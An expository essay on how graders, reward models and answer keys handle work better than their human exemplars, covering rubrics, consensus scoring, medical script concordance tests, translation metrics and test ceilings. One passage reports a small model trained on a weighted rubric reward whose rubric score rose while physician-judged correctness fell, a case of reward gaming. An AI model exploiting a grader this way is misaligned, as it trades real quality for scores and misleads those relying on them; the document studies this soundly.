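# Grading performance that exceeds the range of human exemplars

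## What it means to do better than a grader's examples

Automated grading uses computer programs to judge the quality of work, such as an essay, a piece of software or a robot's attempt to carry a cup across a table. Schools and universities use it to save teachers' time. AI developers use it to train models, which produce far more attempts than people could grade. Some tasks need little judgement, because a computer can compare a final number with the known answer or run a program against a set of tests. For most other work, the grading program has to learn from people what good work is, usually through examples.

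An exemplar is a piece of human work, marked or unmarked, from which a grader learns what good work is. The word comes from education. Grainger, Heck and Carey (2018), in *Are Assessment Exemplars Perceived to Support Self-Regulated Learning in Teacher Education?*, trace it to the assessment theorist D. Royce Sadler, who in 1987 defined exemplars as examples typical of stated levels of quality. Their students received past essays ranging from a fail to a high distinction in some courses, and a single essay in others. A demonstration is an exemplar with no mark, offered only as work worth imitating. The term is common in robotics, where a person guides a robot arm through a task and the robot has to infer which parts of the demonstration matter. A learned grader is a program that assigns marks or rankings using a rule fitted to human examples or judgements.

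The target quality is what a mark is supposed to measure. It differs from the features a grader can see, such as length, vocabulary or running time. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how AI models learn with less human feedback, describes the scores of learned graders as proxies for the intended objective. For complex work, the target can be hard to define even in principle. In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) assumes that each piece of student work has a "true" appraisal which different marking methods approximate, but concedes that this raises the question of what a true appraisal could be.

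Work is out of range when it is better than every exemplar, or good in a way no exemplar was. How a grader treats such work depends heavily on how the grader learned to grade.

### Four ways of learning to grade

The simplest learned graders reward likeness to a human answer. *Focusing on Students, not Machines* (2025) describes a version for short answers, in which an embedding model turns the student's answer and a human reference answer into long lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning. The grade depends on how closely the two lists point in the same direction. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes a subtler way to reward likeness, which trains one language model in two roles. As critic, the model is shown an expert's answer beside a machine's and is rewarded for picking out the expert's. As writer, it is rewarded when the critic mistakes its answer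 for the expert's, with partial credit for a tie. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert work good and all machine work bad encourages this general kind of critic to tell the two apart by style instead of by the quality of the reasoning.

Other graders learn from exemplars that people have already marked, fitting a rule that predicts a human marker's score from the features of the work. *Ensemble ToT of LLMs and Its Application to Automatic Grading System* (2025) cites work of this type by Gobrecht and colleagues, who adapted a language-processing network to scoring and compared its results with existing human grades. AI training uses the same idea in reward models, which are learned graders whose scores train another system. Nemotron Reward, one example in the survey by Yang and colleagues, predicts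 separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

A grader can also learn from comparisons. A person chooses the better of two pieces of work, and the program looks for scores that would make those choices likely. Scores are usually linked to choices by the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers a work scored a to one scored b is exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Equal scores give an even chance, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this approach with imitation. Standard methods look for a scoring rule that *justifies* the demonstrations, meaning one under which they come out nearly as good as possible. The paper's method looks for a rule that *explains* why some demonstrations rank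 above others. A rule that gives every attempt zero justifies any set of demonstrations, but a single pair of unequally ranked attempts rules it out.

Finally, a grader may apply a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that are checked separately and then combined into a mark. People may write the list, or a language model may derive it from expert answers, in which case the exemplars shape the grader indirectly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) stresses that a rubric involves two choices, the criteria and how to combine them. The usual weighted sum lets an answer make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. When a small language model was trained on medical questions using such a sum as the reward, its rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria, which asked whether the answer got the decision right, fell from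 54.1 to 26.0. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, point out that a sum can give the same reward to different patterns of met and unmet criteria. They instead use the whole pattern as evidence about one underlying quality.

### Three ways past the examples

Work can exceed the exemplars on a dimension where they already vary. If the marked essays range from muddled to clear, an essay clearer than any of them continues a trend that the grader has had a chance to observe. A set that runs from fail to high distinction shows more of that trend than a narrower set does, and a single model essay shows none of it.

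Work can also be good on a dimension along which the exemplars did not vary. Sadler describes the human version of this problem, in which a marker uses a fixed list of criteria. A piece of work may have a merit that the list omits but that turns out to be crucial to the judgement, and a marker who applies the list strictly cannot count it. Writing a longer list does not easily solve this. Published lists for written work commonly hold 6 to 12 criteria, and one collection that Sadler assembled from such lists held more than 50 without being exhaustive. For a learned grader, the problem starts earlier, while it is learning from the exemplars. A property that all of them had, or that none had, cannot explain any difference between their marks.

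The remaining case is work that reaches the same goal by an unfamiliar route and is no better for it. For example, a pupil may explain a result correctly in words that the reference answer never uses. Such work falls outside the range of the exemplars only in form, so it should get the same mark as an equally good conventional answer. Graders that rely on similarity to the exemplars may mark it wrongly. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) notes that a response can express the intended scientific meaning with little overlap in wording, or use the reference's words but get the relation between them wrong. According to *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), traditional short-answer systems often struggle with valid alternative explanations. Grainger and colleagues report a similar worry in the education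 literature, that students may take the exemplar for the only way to a good result.

A solution that is better than the examples should be distinguished from one that only takes an unfamiliar route, because the two call for different verdicts. A grader that marks down an unfamiliar solution of ordinary quality has failed to recognise that it is as good as the examples. A grader that rewards unfamiliarity itself makes the opposite error, and might seem to have learned to recognise work better than its examples.

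### Three demands on a grader

The weakest requirement is that the grader give superior work a higher mark than it gives the best exemplar. A grader can meet this requirement by accident if it has learned to reward length, because it will then give a record mark to a very long essay whether the essay is good or bad.

Ranking correctly is harder than giving a higher mark, because the grader must put the better work first in every pair, including pairs in which both works surpass all the exemplars. Suppose two new essays are both better than anything in the training set, and one is much better than the other. A grader that gives both the top mark has met the requirement for a higher mark but has not ranked them. Rubrics are prone to this failure. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) observes that counting criteria as either met or unmet produces many ties, and once a work has met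 every criterion, a better one cannot score higher.

The hardest task for a grader is to measure correctly how much better the work is. A ranking does not contain this information. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 put three works in the same order as scores of 1, 2 and 300, so a grader can order everything perfectly and still be very wrong about the distances between works. Published tests do not always measure this. When Brown and colleagues compared their learned scores with the true scores of attempts better than any demonstration, they first rescaled the learned scores to the range of the true ones. This is a fair way to test whether the two rise together, which was their question, but it does not measure the size of an improvement in real units. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a grader for robot behaviour trained on both progress marks and comparisons, reports the ranking of attempts separately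 from the score difference between successes and failures.

How the grades will be used determines whether a grader only has to rank performances or also has to measure how much better one is than another. A ranking is enough to award a single prize in a competition, but someone deciding whether a better program is worth the cost of replacing the old one needs to know how much better it is.

### Five programs and two newcomers

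Suppose an instructor marks five programs on a scale from 1 to 6. All five do the same job correctly and include a safety check, such as a test that the data are intact before the program overwrites them. They differ only in how long they take. The instructor then receives two new programs that each take 10 seconds. The fast program reaches that time through better design and keeps the check, while the shortcut program reaches it only by leaving the check out.

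| Program | Running time | Safety check | Instructor's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 seconds | yes | 2 |
| B | 80 seconds | yes | 3 |
| C | 60 seconds | yes | 4 |
| D | 50 seconds | yes | 4.5 |
| E | 40 seconds | yes | 5 |
| Fast program | 10 seconds | yes | none yet |
| Shortcut program | 10 seconds | no | none yet |

The five marks lie exactly on a straight line. Each mark equals 7 minus one-twentieth of the running time in seconds, so every 20 seconds saved adds one mark.

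The fast program goes further along a dimension on which the examples varied. An ideal grader would give it more than 5 and rank it above all five exemplars. The grader would also report that the program takes a quarter of the time of the best exemplar and that, if each further second saved is worth as much as it was among the exemplars, it deserves 1.5 marks more. That makes 6.5, which is above the top of the scale, so the grader would have to give it 6 and report the full assessment separately. But perhaps nobody who uses the program notices a difference below 30 seconds, in which case the last part of the gain is worth very little. The ranking is much safer than the amount, because it requires only that faster remains better.

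For the shortcut program, the ideal verdict depends on what the check is for. If the check is redundant, because some other system already protects the data, the shortcut program is as good as the fast one and should tie with it. If the check prevents rare but serious losses, the program belongs below the fast one, and if it is indispensable, below all five exemplars, whatever its speed. An ideal grader knows which of these holds. A grader that has seen only the five examples does not, and a little algebra shows why. Let the check be worth c marks. Then the rule

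mark = 7 − c − (running time / 20) + (c if the program has the check)

reproduces all five marks perfectly for every value of c, since each exemplar loses c and gets it back. The shortcut program does not get it back, and its predicted mark is 6.5 − c. With c at 0 it beats every exemplar. With c at 5 it gets 1.5 and comes last.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) analyses the same difficulty with a robot that crosses grass and dirt to reach a target. The designer tests the robot's scoring rule only on terrain without lava. A rule that ignores lava and a rule that penalises it produce the same behaviour there, so the paper argues that the robot should treat the two as equally likely, even though the designer wrote the one that ignores lava. Comparing the five programs with each other does not help either, because the check cancels out of every pair. *Asking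 Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) makes this point about robots that learn by asking people to choose between two movements. If both movements agree on the features a question concerns, the answer carries no information.

Five checks out of five may itself be a hint that the programmers valued the check, since people tend to keep what they care about steady. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) build on this idea in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, where features vary little between demonstrations if demonstrators consistently attend to them. But they also point out that a feature may stay constant because the training situation gave nobody a chance to vary it. Their method therefore compares the observed variation with what one would expect from demonstrators who did not care. If programmers indifferent to the check would each include it half the time, all five would do so by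 chance only once in 32 cases, so the pattern is decent evidence that they valued it. If all five started from a template that already contained the check, the pattern is no evidence. In both cases, the information comes from how the programs were written, not from their marks.

A different kind of example might help, though more of the same kind would not. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a study of AI systems that learn a stand-in for the intended goal, uses the term "distinguishing" for training situations in which the stand-in and the intended goal call for different behavior. According to the paper, a learner may need further assumptions if no such situation is available. A distinguishing example for the instructor's grading would be a 60-second program without the check. If the instructor gave it 4, the same as program C, the check would be worth no marks.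 If the instructor gave it 1, the check would be worth 3 marks, and the shortcut program would get 3.5 and rank between B and C, assuming the deduction is the same at every speed.

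## Marking by agreement with experts or with a reference answer

A grader can mark work without deciding what makes it good by checking how closely it agrees with what people have already produced. When a question has no official answer, psychologists and medical schools put it to a group, often of experts, and give the most credit to the answer that most of the group chose. An answer key made this way is called a consensus key. Graders usually compare translations and summaries, which no two people write identically, with a reference answer written by one person.

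### Answer keys made from popular answers

Barchard and Russell (2006), in *Bias in consensus scoring, with examples from ability emotional intelligence tests*, explain consensus scoring with a picture of a face. Suppose that 5 percent of the group whose answers set the key say the face is happy, 60 percent sad, 20 percent scared and 15 percent angry. Proportion consensus scoring gives each answer the share of the group that chose it, so "sad" gets 0.60 and "happy" gets 0.05. Mode consensus scoring gives 1 to "sad" and 0 to everything else. Neither method requires knowing what the person in the picture felt. If the person was happy but few people can tell, someone who answers correctly gets 0.05 under proportion scoring, a twelfth of the credit for "sad".

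The same arithmetic limits the score on a whole test. Anyone who gives the group's most popular answer to every question gets the highest possible total, so a person who sees more than the group can lose marks by departing from those answers but can't gain any.

Making the key from experts' answers raises the standard, but an answer that is better than the experts' still gets no credit for being better. Barchard and Russell consider expert keys promising in principle, because a majority of experts is more likely to be right than a majority of people in general. They also warn that experts can be hard to identify in a field such as emotion, and that choosing them may introduce bias.

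Their main result is that when a large group and a small one favour different answers, mode scoring usually rewards the large group and penalises the small one, whichever is right. They point out that experts are a small group who know more than the average person. Proportion scoring is usually fairer, but it has the same bias when each group is unanimous but the two disagree. If 90 people choose B and 10 choose A, B scores 0.90 and A scores 0.10. A few unusually perceptive people who all see the same correct answer would be scored like those 10.

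An answer key based on the most popular answers works well for easy questions, because when nearly everyone knows the answer, the popular answer is almost always correct. It works badly when most people make the same mistake, because that mistake then earns the marks. This is a problem for hard questions, which a test needs in order to distinguish good performers from very good ones.

### The ceiling of an emotional intelligence test

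The best-known test with a consensus key is the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT). Test-takers answer 141 items, rating, for example, how strongly a face expresses a certain emotion. The test has two keys, one based on the general public's answers and the other on those of emotion experts.

Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, analysed the answers of 729 people in French-speaking Belgium. To find the levels of ability at which the test tells people apart, they used item response theory, a set of statistical models that place people's ability and the difficulty of questions on one scale. The MSCEIT was most informative about people more than one standard deviation below the average. People of middling and high ability tended to give the same answers, so the test had a ceiling, a point above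 which it gives the same mark to unequal performances.

The expert key did not remove the ceiling, because it hardly differed from the public one. On 97 of the 141 items, scores under the two keys correlated above .90. In an earlier version of the test, the overall correlation between the keys had been only .26. Fiori and colleagues suspect that the test's developers raised it to .98 by changing the items until experts and the public agreed, and that this somewhat lowered the items' quality. They contrast these items with spotting a fake smile, which is difficult for all but a small group of experts, and argue that the key for such an item should follow those experts.

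The study by Fiori and colleagues is better evidence that the items were too easy than that the expert key marked down the best people. They estimated each person's ability from answers scored with that key, so anyone who saw what the experts had missed would have come out as less able. On several items, however, the experts' preferred answer was not associated with the highest ability, which suggests that the key was doubtful for those items.

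The creators of the MSCEIT have since given up consensus scoring. In *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025) argue for "veridical" scoring, which scores answers by whether they are correct, as established intelligence tests do. Under the old expert key, an answer chosen by 81 percent of the experts earned 0.81. For the new test, eight psychologists who had published in the field received manuals of 12 to 22 pages summarising research on each area. They rated every possible answer to 159 items, discussed their disagreements and dropped items with no clear answer. An examinee can now get full credit for an answer the research supports, even if most people would miss it.

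This is a real gain, but an item stays in the test only if the panel can settle on an answer, so the procedure tends to remove questions on which an examinee might know better than the panel. High scores also remain less precise. On a scale with an average of 100, a score of 130 has a margin of error of 14.7 points either way, against 8.8 points for a score of 85. Mayer and colleagues had tried to reduce this difference, partly by removing items that were too easy, and they suspect that it may be common in tests of reasoning about people. Dropping the consensus key evidently does not remove the need to write hard questions with defensible answers.

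### How a fallible key can reverse a ranking

A ceiling makes good and very good examinees look alike. A key with mistakes can put them in the wrong order, which is worse. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves this for AI models used as judges, where one model's answers serve as the key for marking others. The result applies equally to a key made by people.

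Suppose a test has 100 yes/no questions and the answer key is right on 80 of them. Anna and Ben both answer those 80 correctly. Of the other 20, Anna gets 5 right and Ben gets 15, so their true scores are 85 and 95. Since the key is wrong on those 20 and each question has only two options, only wrong answers match the key. Anna has 15 wrong answers and Ben has 5, so Anna is marked at 80 + 15 = 95 and Ben at 80 + 5 = 85. The grader therefore puts Anna ten marks ahead of Ben, although her true score is ten marks lower than his.

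More generally, an examinee who is right on all 80 questions that the key has right, and on g of the other 20, has a true score of 80 + g but agrees with the key on 100 − g questions. Each correct answer beyond the 80 therefore lowers the mark by one. A weaker examinee whose correct answers all lie among the key's 80 shares all 20 of the key's mistakes, so agreement is the true score plus 20 and rises with it.

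| Examinee | True score | Agreement with the key |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60 | 80 |
| Fair | 70 | 90 |
| Identical to the key | 80 | 100 |
| Anna | 85 | 95 |
| Ben | 95 | 85 |
| Perfect | 100 | 80 |

This table supports using consensus keys when examinees are weaker than the key, because agreement then ranks them as well as their true scores would. Beyond that point, agreement falls as true scores rise, and a perfect examinee gets the same agreement score as one who got 60 questions right.

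The proof assumes that each question has two options and that the better examinees are right wherever the key is right. With more options, an examinee and the key can both be wrong but give different answers. If their wrong answers match one time in three, Anna agrees with the key on 85 questions and Ben on about 82. If they never match, both agree with it on 80. Extra options can therefore reduce the reversal to a tie, but they put Ben ahead only if his wrong answers are more than three times as likely as Anna's to match the key's.

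Dropping the other assumption makes more difference. Real examinees sometimes miss questions that the key has right. On a two-option test, Ben's true lead over Anna is his lead on the questions the key has right plus his lead on those it has wrong, while his lead in agreement is the first number minus the second. Agreement ranks the two correctly whenever most of Ben's advantage comes from questions that the key has right. If examinees' mistakes are unrelated to the key's, and Anna is right 85 percent of the time on both kinds of question and Ben 95 percent, Anna will agree with the key on about 71 questions and Ben on about 77. The order is right, but the gap has narrowed and both score far below anyone who repeats the key's mistakes.

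Earlier work by Mania and Sra, cited by Dorner and colleagues, suggests that the reversal is closer to reality. It found that when one classification program is better than another, the better one is mostly right wherever the other is right. Dorner and colleagues ran their own tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. In a partly artificial test, they used the answers of GPT-4, which is right 84 percent of the time, as a key for marking Claude Sonnet and a series of invented improvements on it, made by correcting some of Claude's wrong answers. The resulting ranking was badly wrong. In a more realistic test, they used the answers of Llama 3 70B, which is right 79 percent of the time, to mark the ten models that had scored best on MMLU by July 2024. The ranking changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. Real models evidently share enough mistakes with the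 key to distort a ranking, though not enough to reverse it completely.

A key that usually agrees with the truth can still rank examinees wrongly. If 90 percent of a grader's verdicts on each examinee are correct, the errors could all favour the examinee or all count against them, so the total could be 10 points too high or too low. The order of two examinees is therefore certain only if they differ by more than 20 points. The best AI models often differ by only a few points, and by the paper's calculation, guaranteeing their order would require more than 99 percent correct verdicts on every model. This is the worst case, and biases that affect all examinees equally do not change a ranking, but the agreement rate does not show which case applies. A sample of expert labels can correct such a bias, but if the judge is no more accurate than the model it marks, its verdicts can at best halve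 the number of labels needed.

### Language models marked against panels of doctors

In one case from medicine, examinees may have had worse judgement than the experts behind the answer key, or may have known things those experts did not. The script concordance test assesses medical students' and doctors' judgement under uncertainty. Each item describes a patient and a possible diagnosis or treatment, then adds a piece of information. In *The script concordance test*, Custers (2018) explains that examinees rate the effect of this information on a diagnosis from −2 (all but ruled out) through 0 (no change) to +2 (almost certain). Credit depends on how many members of an expert panel gave the same rating. If the most popular rating earns a full mark, and six of ten experts choose +1, three choose 0 and one chooses +2, then 0 earns half a mark and +2 earns a sixth.

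In their construction guidelines, *Script Concordance Tests* (2008), Fournier, Demeester and Charlin infer that close agreement with the panel corresponds to the best use of the information. *Pain Management in Older Adults* (2026), which describes a test keyed to the ratings of 13 geriatricians, more modestly treats the scores as agreement with pooled expert opinion, not with an external standard.

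Liam McCoy, a neurology resident at the University of Alberta, and colleagues gave 750 of these items to language models and compared the results with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). In the preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, GPT-4o scored highest of four models with 63.6 percent, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 58.8, o1-preview with 58.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 54.4. The final version, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, covered ten models. According to a summary in PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8 percent. GPT-4o scored 63.9, o1-preview 58.2, DeepSeek R1 55.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 52.1. Models matched or beat the students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians. Today's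 models are much stronger than any of these, but the scores are still hard to interpret.

McCoy's team concluded that the models were overconfident, choosing extreme ratings too often and failing to recognise when new information should change nothing. Models trained to reason at length were especially prone to this. That may be why GPT-4o, which had no such training, came second. McCoy told The Gateway, in *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*, that about 30 percent of the items contained irrelevant details, and that the models treated these as significant around 90 percent of the time. If the team's reading is right, the low scores reflect a serious fault, because a doctor who revised a diagnosis with every irrelevant detail would be dangerous.

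But the models would also have scored badly if they had merely used the scale differently from the panel, or if the panel had been wrong. Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013), in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*, reanalysed results from such tests and found that examinees could greatly raise their scores by never choosing −2 or +2. Someone who answered 0 to every item would have outscored most of those who used the scale as intended. A model that readily chooses −2 or +2 will therefore lose marks even where those ratings are justified.

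Panels make mistakes, too. *Summative assessment of 5th year medical students' clinical reasoning* reports that many of the test developers' colleagues were uncomfortable choosing extreme descriptions such as "essential". When the developers reviewed items on which the experts disagreed, they found data-entry errors and ambiguous questions, but also items on which some experts were "simply wrong". Disagreement is common in this kind of work. *ER-Reason* (2025), which builds script concordance items from emergency room notes, cites a comparable evaluation in which physicians scoring lists of possible diagnoses agreed exactly only 54 percent of the time. For its own answer key, two attending physicians rated each step separately and a third settled their disagreements, which gives each question a single answer, though still one reached by consensus.

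The scores still carry information. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, simulated an examinee who guessed at random on three published tests and scored two standard deviations below the average of the real examinees. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region*, a review of specialist exams in German-speaking countries, cites a study by Brailovsky and colleagues in which scores rose with training and predicted results in later oral exams. *Consensus Based Measurement* (2005) reports that tests of practical judgement gave much the same scores whether the key came from experts or from the examinees themselves. These results support using a consensus key for trainees, who are mostly weaker than the panel. They are much weaker evidence for using one with an examinee who may be stronger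 than the panel in some respects, and two groups can agree because they make the same mistakes.

A later study gives some reason to think that a language model could be such an examinee. *Study shows LLMs can diagnose ER patients more accurately than physicians* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports on an article in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1 gave the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67 percent of early emergency cases, compared with about 50 to 55 percent for physicians. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) adds that there were 76 cases, and that the two doctors who judged the answers did not know which came from a physician. Yet o1-preview, an early version of the same model, had done worse than senior residents on the script concordance items. Both results can be right, because naming a diagnosis is a different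 task from judging how much one detail should change it, and a model might be good at the first while overreacting to details.

Researchers could settle the matter with patient records. For each item, they could count how often the diagnosis proved correct among many similar patients with the new finding and without it. This would measure the change in probability independently of the panel and the models. If the models had answered +2 where the records showed a small change, they would be overconfident. If the panel had answered +1 where the records showed near certainty, the models would have lost marks for correct answers. The supposedly irrelevant details need the same check. If they are irrelevant only because the panel rated them 0, the 90 percent figure is just another measure of disagreement with the panel.

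An easier test would be to mark only the direction of the change. Lineberry and colleagues recommend a three-point scale, according to the review of German-language exams. If the models caught up with the doctors on such a scale, their low scores would have come mainly from choosing extreme ratings. If they stayed behind, the dispute would be about which findings matter, and settling it would require the records. The irrelevant details are the best evidence so far of real overconfidence, because it is unlikely that most of them matter. The overall scores are much weaker evidence, because the scoring method penalises extreme ratings whether or not they are right.

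### Likeness to a reference answer

Graders cannot simply check written answers against a key, so they measure how similar the answers are to a reference. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002 for machine translation, calculates what share of the machine's words and short phrases also occur in a human translation, and lowers the score if the machine's translation is too short. ROUGE, a related family of measures for summaries, mainly counts how much of a human summary's wording appears in the machine's summary. A copy of the reference gets the highest possible score on both, so no text can score higher than the human one.

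Suppose the reference reads "The committee postponed the vote until Friday". A translation that ends in "Monday" instead shares six of its seven words with the reference, although the error could make someone miss the vote. "Members delayed voting to Friday" has the right meaning but shares only one of its five words. If the original text said Monday and the human translator wrote "Friday" by mistake, the grader would reward the machine for repeating the mistake, just as a consensus key from a one-person panel would.

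*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared summaries by GPT-3, which had received only a short instruction, with those of systems trained on human reference summaries. Readers strongly preferred GPT-3's summaries, but measures of similarity to the references gave them lower scores. The trained systems had learned the reference writers' habits, such as their length and choice of detail, and these habits raised their scores.

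Translation researchers have moved on to learned metrics such as COMET, which are neural networks trained on human ratings of translations. COMET takes in the original text as well as the translation and the reference, so in principle it can learn to recognize places where the translation is faithful to the original and the reference is not. A copy of the reference no longer gets the top score automatically.

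In the 2024 and 2025 annual evaluations of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), human evaluators rated the leading systems as good as the human reference or better for some language pairs, but not all. On the whole, metrics that use a reference still worked in those cases. They should have begun to fail if a reference worked like the fallible key in the example of Anna and Ben. *Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag et al., 2024) found that metrics trained on human ratings still performed well on translations by large language models. The 2025 report, whose title includes the phrase "References Still Help", found that large language models used as judges were strong at ranking whole systems, but that older metrics with access to a reference did better on individual passages.

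An imperfect reference can still help a grader that doesn't treat it as the standard. A learned metric can use the reference as evidence of what the original means, and a translation somewhat worse than the one being graded may still be good evidence. The WMT results show that the danger comes from rewarding similarity to the reference, and that a grader can use a human answer without doing so. They don't show that the metrics correctly measure *how far* a translation surpasses the reference, because the comparisons mix systems and passages of all levels.

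### Imitation as the standard

Some methods reward a learner for resembling a set of demonstrations overall, instead of for matching any one answer. The best known is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016 for tasks such as teaching a simulated body to walk. GAIL trains two programs together, a learner and a critic. The critic receives a mix of the learner's actions and actions from human or expert demonstrations, and estimates which are which. The learner gets more reward for actions that the critic rates as more likely to have come from the demonstrations. The critic then trains on the learner's new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

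A short formula shows where this leads. Let d be how often a certain action occurs in the demonstrations and m how often it occurs in the learner's attempts. If the critic sees equal amounts of both, its best estimate of the chance that the action came from a demonstration is

d / (d + m).

When the learner behaves exactly like the demonstrators, m equals d for every action and the critic's estimate is always one half. The critic is then no more accurate than chance, and the learner has reached its goal. If the learner finds an action that no demonstrator ever took, d is 0, so the estimate is also 0, however good the action is.

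Marking a learner by how hard it is to distinguish from experts is reasonable when the demonstrations are excellent and nobody can say exactly why. A learner that starts out clumsy will improve greatly this way. Cai and colleagues apply the same idea to written answers, using a writer and a critic.

In practice the critic is trained on a limited number of demonstrations and has to extrapolate from them, so a better attempt may get a good score for a while. Further training lowers that score, because the more often the learner repeats the improvement, the more examples the critic has of something that only the learner does. The instructor's five programs took between 40 and 100 seconds, so a well-trained critic would classify both the 10-second program and a 1,000-second program as the learner's and give them the same low score.

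## Ceilings and extrapolation in graders that predict marks

A grader that learns from marks has an advantage over a critic that only learns what the demonstrators' work looks like. It can learn from the instructor's marks that 40 seconds is better than 60 and 60 is better than 80, so it can treat a 10-second program as an improvement rather than just as unusual. Three problems, each needing its own fix, can still stop it from giving credit for that improvement: the marking scale may end too soon, the tasks may be too easy, or the grader may have fitted a rule that levels off.

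### Marks that stop at the top of the scale

The instructor's scale ends at 6. At one mark for every 20 seconds saved, a 20-second program earns 6, and so does every faster program. The marks don't show how good the best programs are, so a grader trained on them can't learn this from them.

Capped marks also distort the rest of the rule. Suppose the instructor adds three exemplars that take 20, 10 and 5 seconds, all with the safety check, and gives each a 6. The best-fitting straight line through the original five programs gave one mark for every 20 seconds saved and predicted 6.5 for a 10-second program. The line through all eight gives only 0.88 marks for every 20 seconds saved and predicts 6.1. Adding excellent exemplars has reduced the marks the grader gives for speed, because the fit treats each 6 as exactly 6 when the instructor meant at least 6.

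The standard statistical correction, which the economist James Tobin introduced in 1958, treats a top mark as a lower limit. If the top mark is 6, a prediction of 6.5 for a program marked 6 no longer counts as an error. This corrects the slope of the line, but it assumes that the trend among the uncapped marks continues above the cap. Another option is to ask markers which of two works is better, since a comparison has no top mark.

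In the *Science* article by Brodeur and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 outdid physicians on early emergency diagnoses and nearly reached the ceiling of a clinical reasoning scale. According to Epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), the model earned a perfect score on that scale in 78 of 80 cases, well ahead of attending physicians, residents and earlier AI systems. Even if its other two answers scored zero, it averaged 9.75 out of 10, so no later model could beat it by more than a quarter of a point. The result is good evidence that o1 did better than the doctors on this scale, but the scale has little room to show whether a later model reasons better than o1. A grader trained on these 80 scores would learn almost nothing from them, because 78 are the same.

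Other tests in the same article left more room for improvement, though the amount depended on how strictly the researchers defined success. On 143 difficult published cases, o1 put the correct diagnosis first 52 percent of the time and included it somewhere in its list 78.3 percent of the time. When near misses also counted, its score was 97.9 percent. A better model could therefore gain 48 points under the strictest standard and about 2 under the loosest.

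### Tests without hard enough questions

A test can have a ceiling even if nobody has capped the scale on which it reports ability. In the simplest form of item response theory, the one-parameter model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a question in place of the second work, so a person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has an even chance of answering it correctly. The formula puts no upper limit on ability. A common way to score a person is to find the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of θ that makes that person's actual answers most probable.

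When someone gets every question right, no finite ability makes that score most likely. On a test of three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, a person with an ability of 1 has a 32 percent chance of answering all three correctly. The chance is 82 percent at an ability of 3 and 97 percent at 5, and it keeps rising towards 100 percent. A higher ability always makes a perfect score more likely, so the estimate is infinite. Briggs's *Person Parameter Estimation in IRT* shows this with the answers of 1,500 students to 31 mathematics questions from a Colorado state test. Two students got every question right, and the software returned an infinite ability for both.

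Precision is already poor just below the maximum. *Insight orientation scale*, a study of a questionnaire with a maximum of 28 points, reports a standard error of 0.64 for a score of 14 and 1.09 for a score of 27. Going from 13 points to 14 raises the estimate by 0.41, while going from 26 to 27 raises it by 0.88, so one lucky answer shifts the estimate about twice as much near the top as in the middle.

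Test analysts have ways to handle infinite estimates, but none of them shows how able the perfect scorers are. One is to leave these people out, as *Rasch Analysis of the Mathematics Self Concept Questionnaire* (2018) does before estimating item difficulty. Another is to assume a distribution of ability in the population, which makes the estimate finite, but its value then depends heavily on the method. In *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, Choi (2026) reanalysed data from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, on a scale where 100 percent means full mastery. People with perfect scores were placed at 67, 75 or 100 percent, depending on the estimation method.

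Choi had hoped that a scale with a fixed top would tell strong examinees apart better than the usual unbounded one. He simulated a test and, keeping the questions the same, raised the examinees' average ability until about a quarter of them answered everything correctly. Among the top fifth of examinees, the rank correlation between estimated and true ability, which is 1 when the two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.55 to 0.28. The number of different estimates in that group fell from 369 to about 43. The bounded scale did no better. Choi points out that no model can separate people who answer every question correctly, because their data are identical.

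### Giving children a test made for older students

Only harder questions can supply the missing information. Educational psychologists have long known this from gifted children, who tend to score near the maximum on tests for their own age. They therefore use above-level testing, which gives children tests intended for older students. Warne (2012) recounts that the psychologist Lewis Terman gave the eighth-grade level of an achievement test to 100 children with high IQs and an average age of just under ten. Terman explained in 1926 that gifted eighth-graders would have been unsuitable because too many of them would have scored at or near the maximum.

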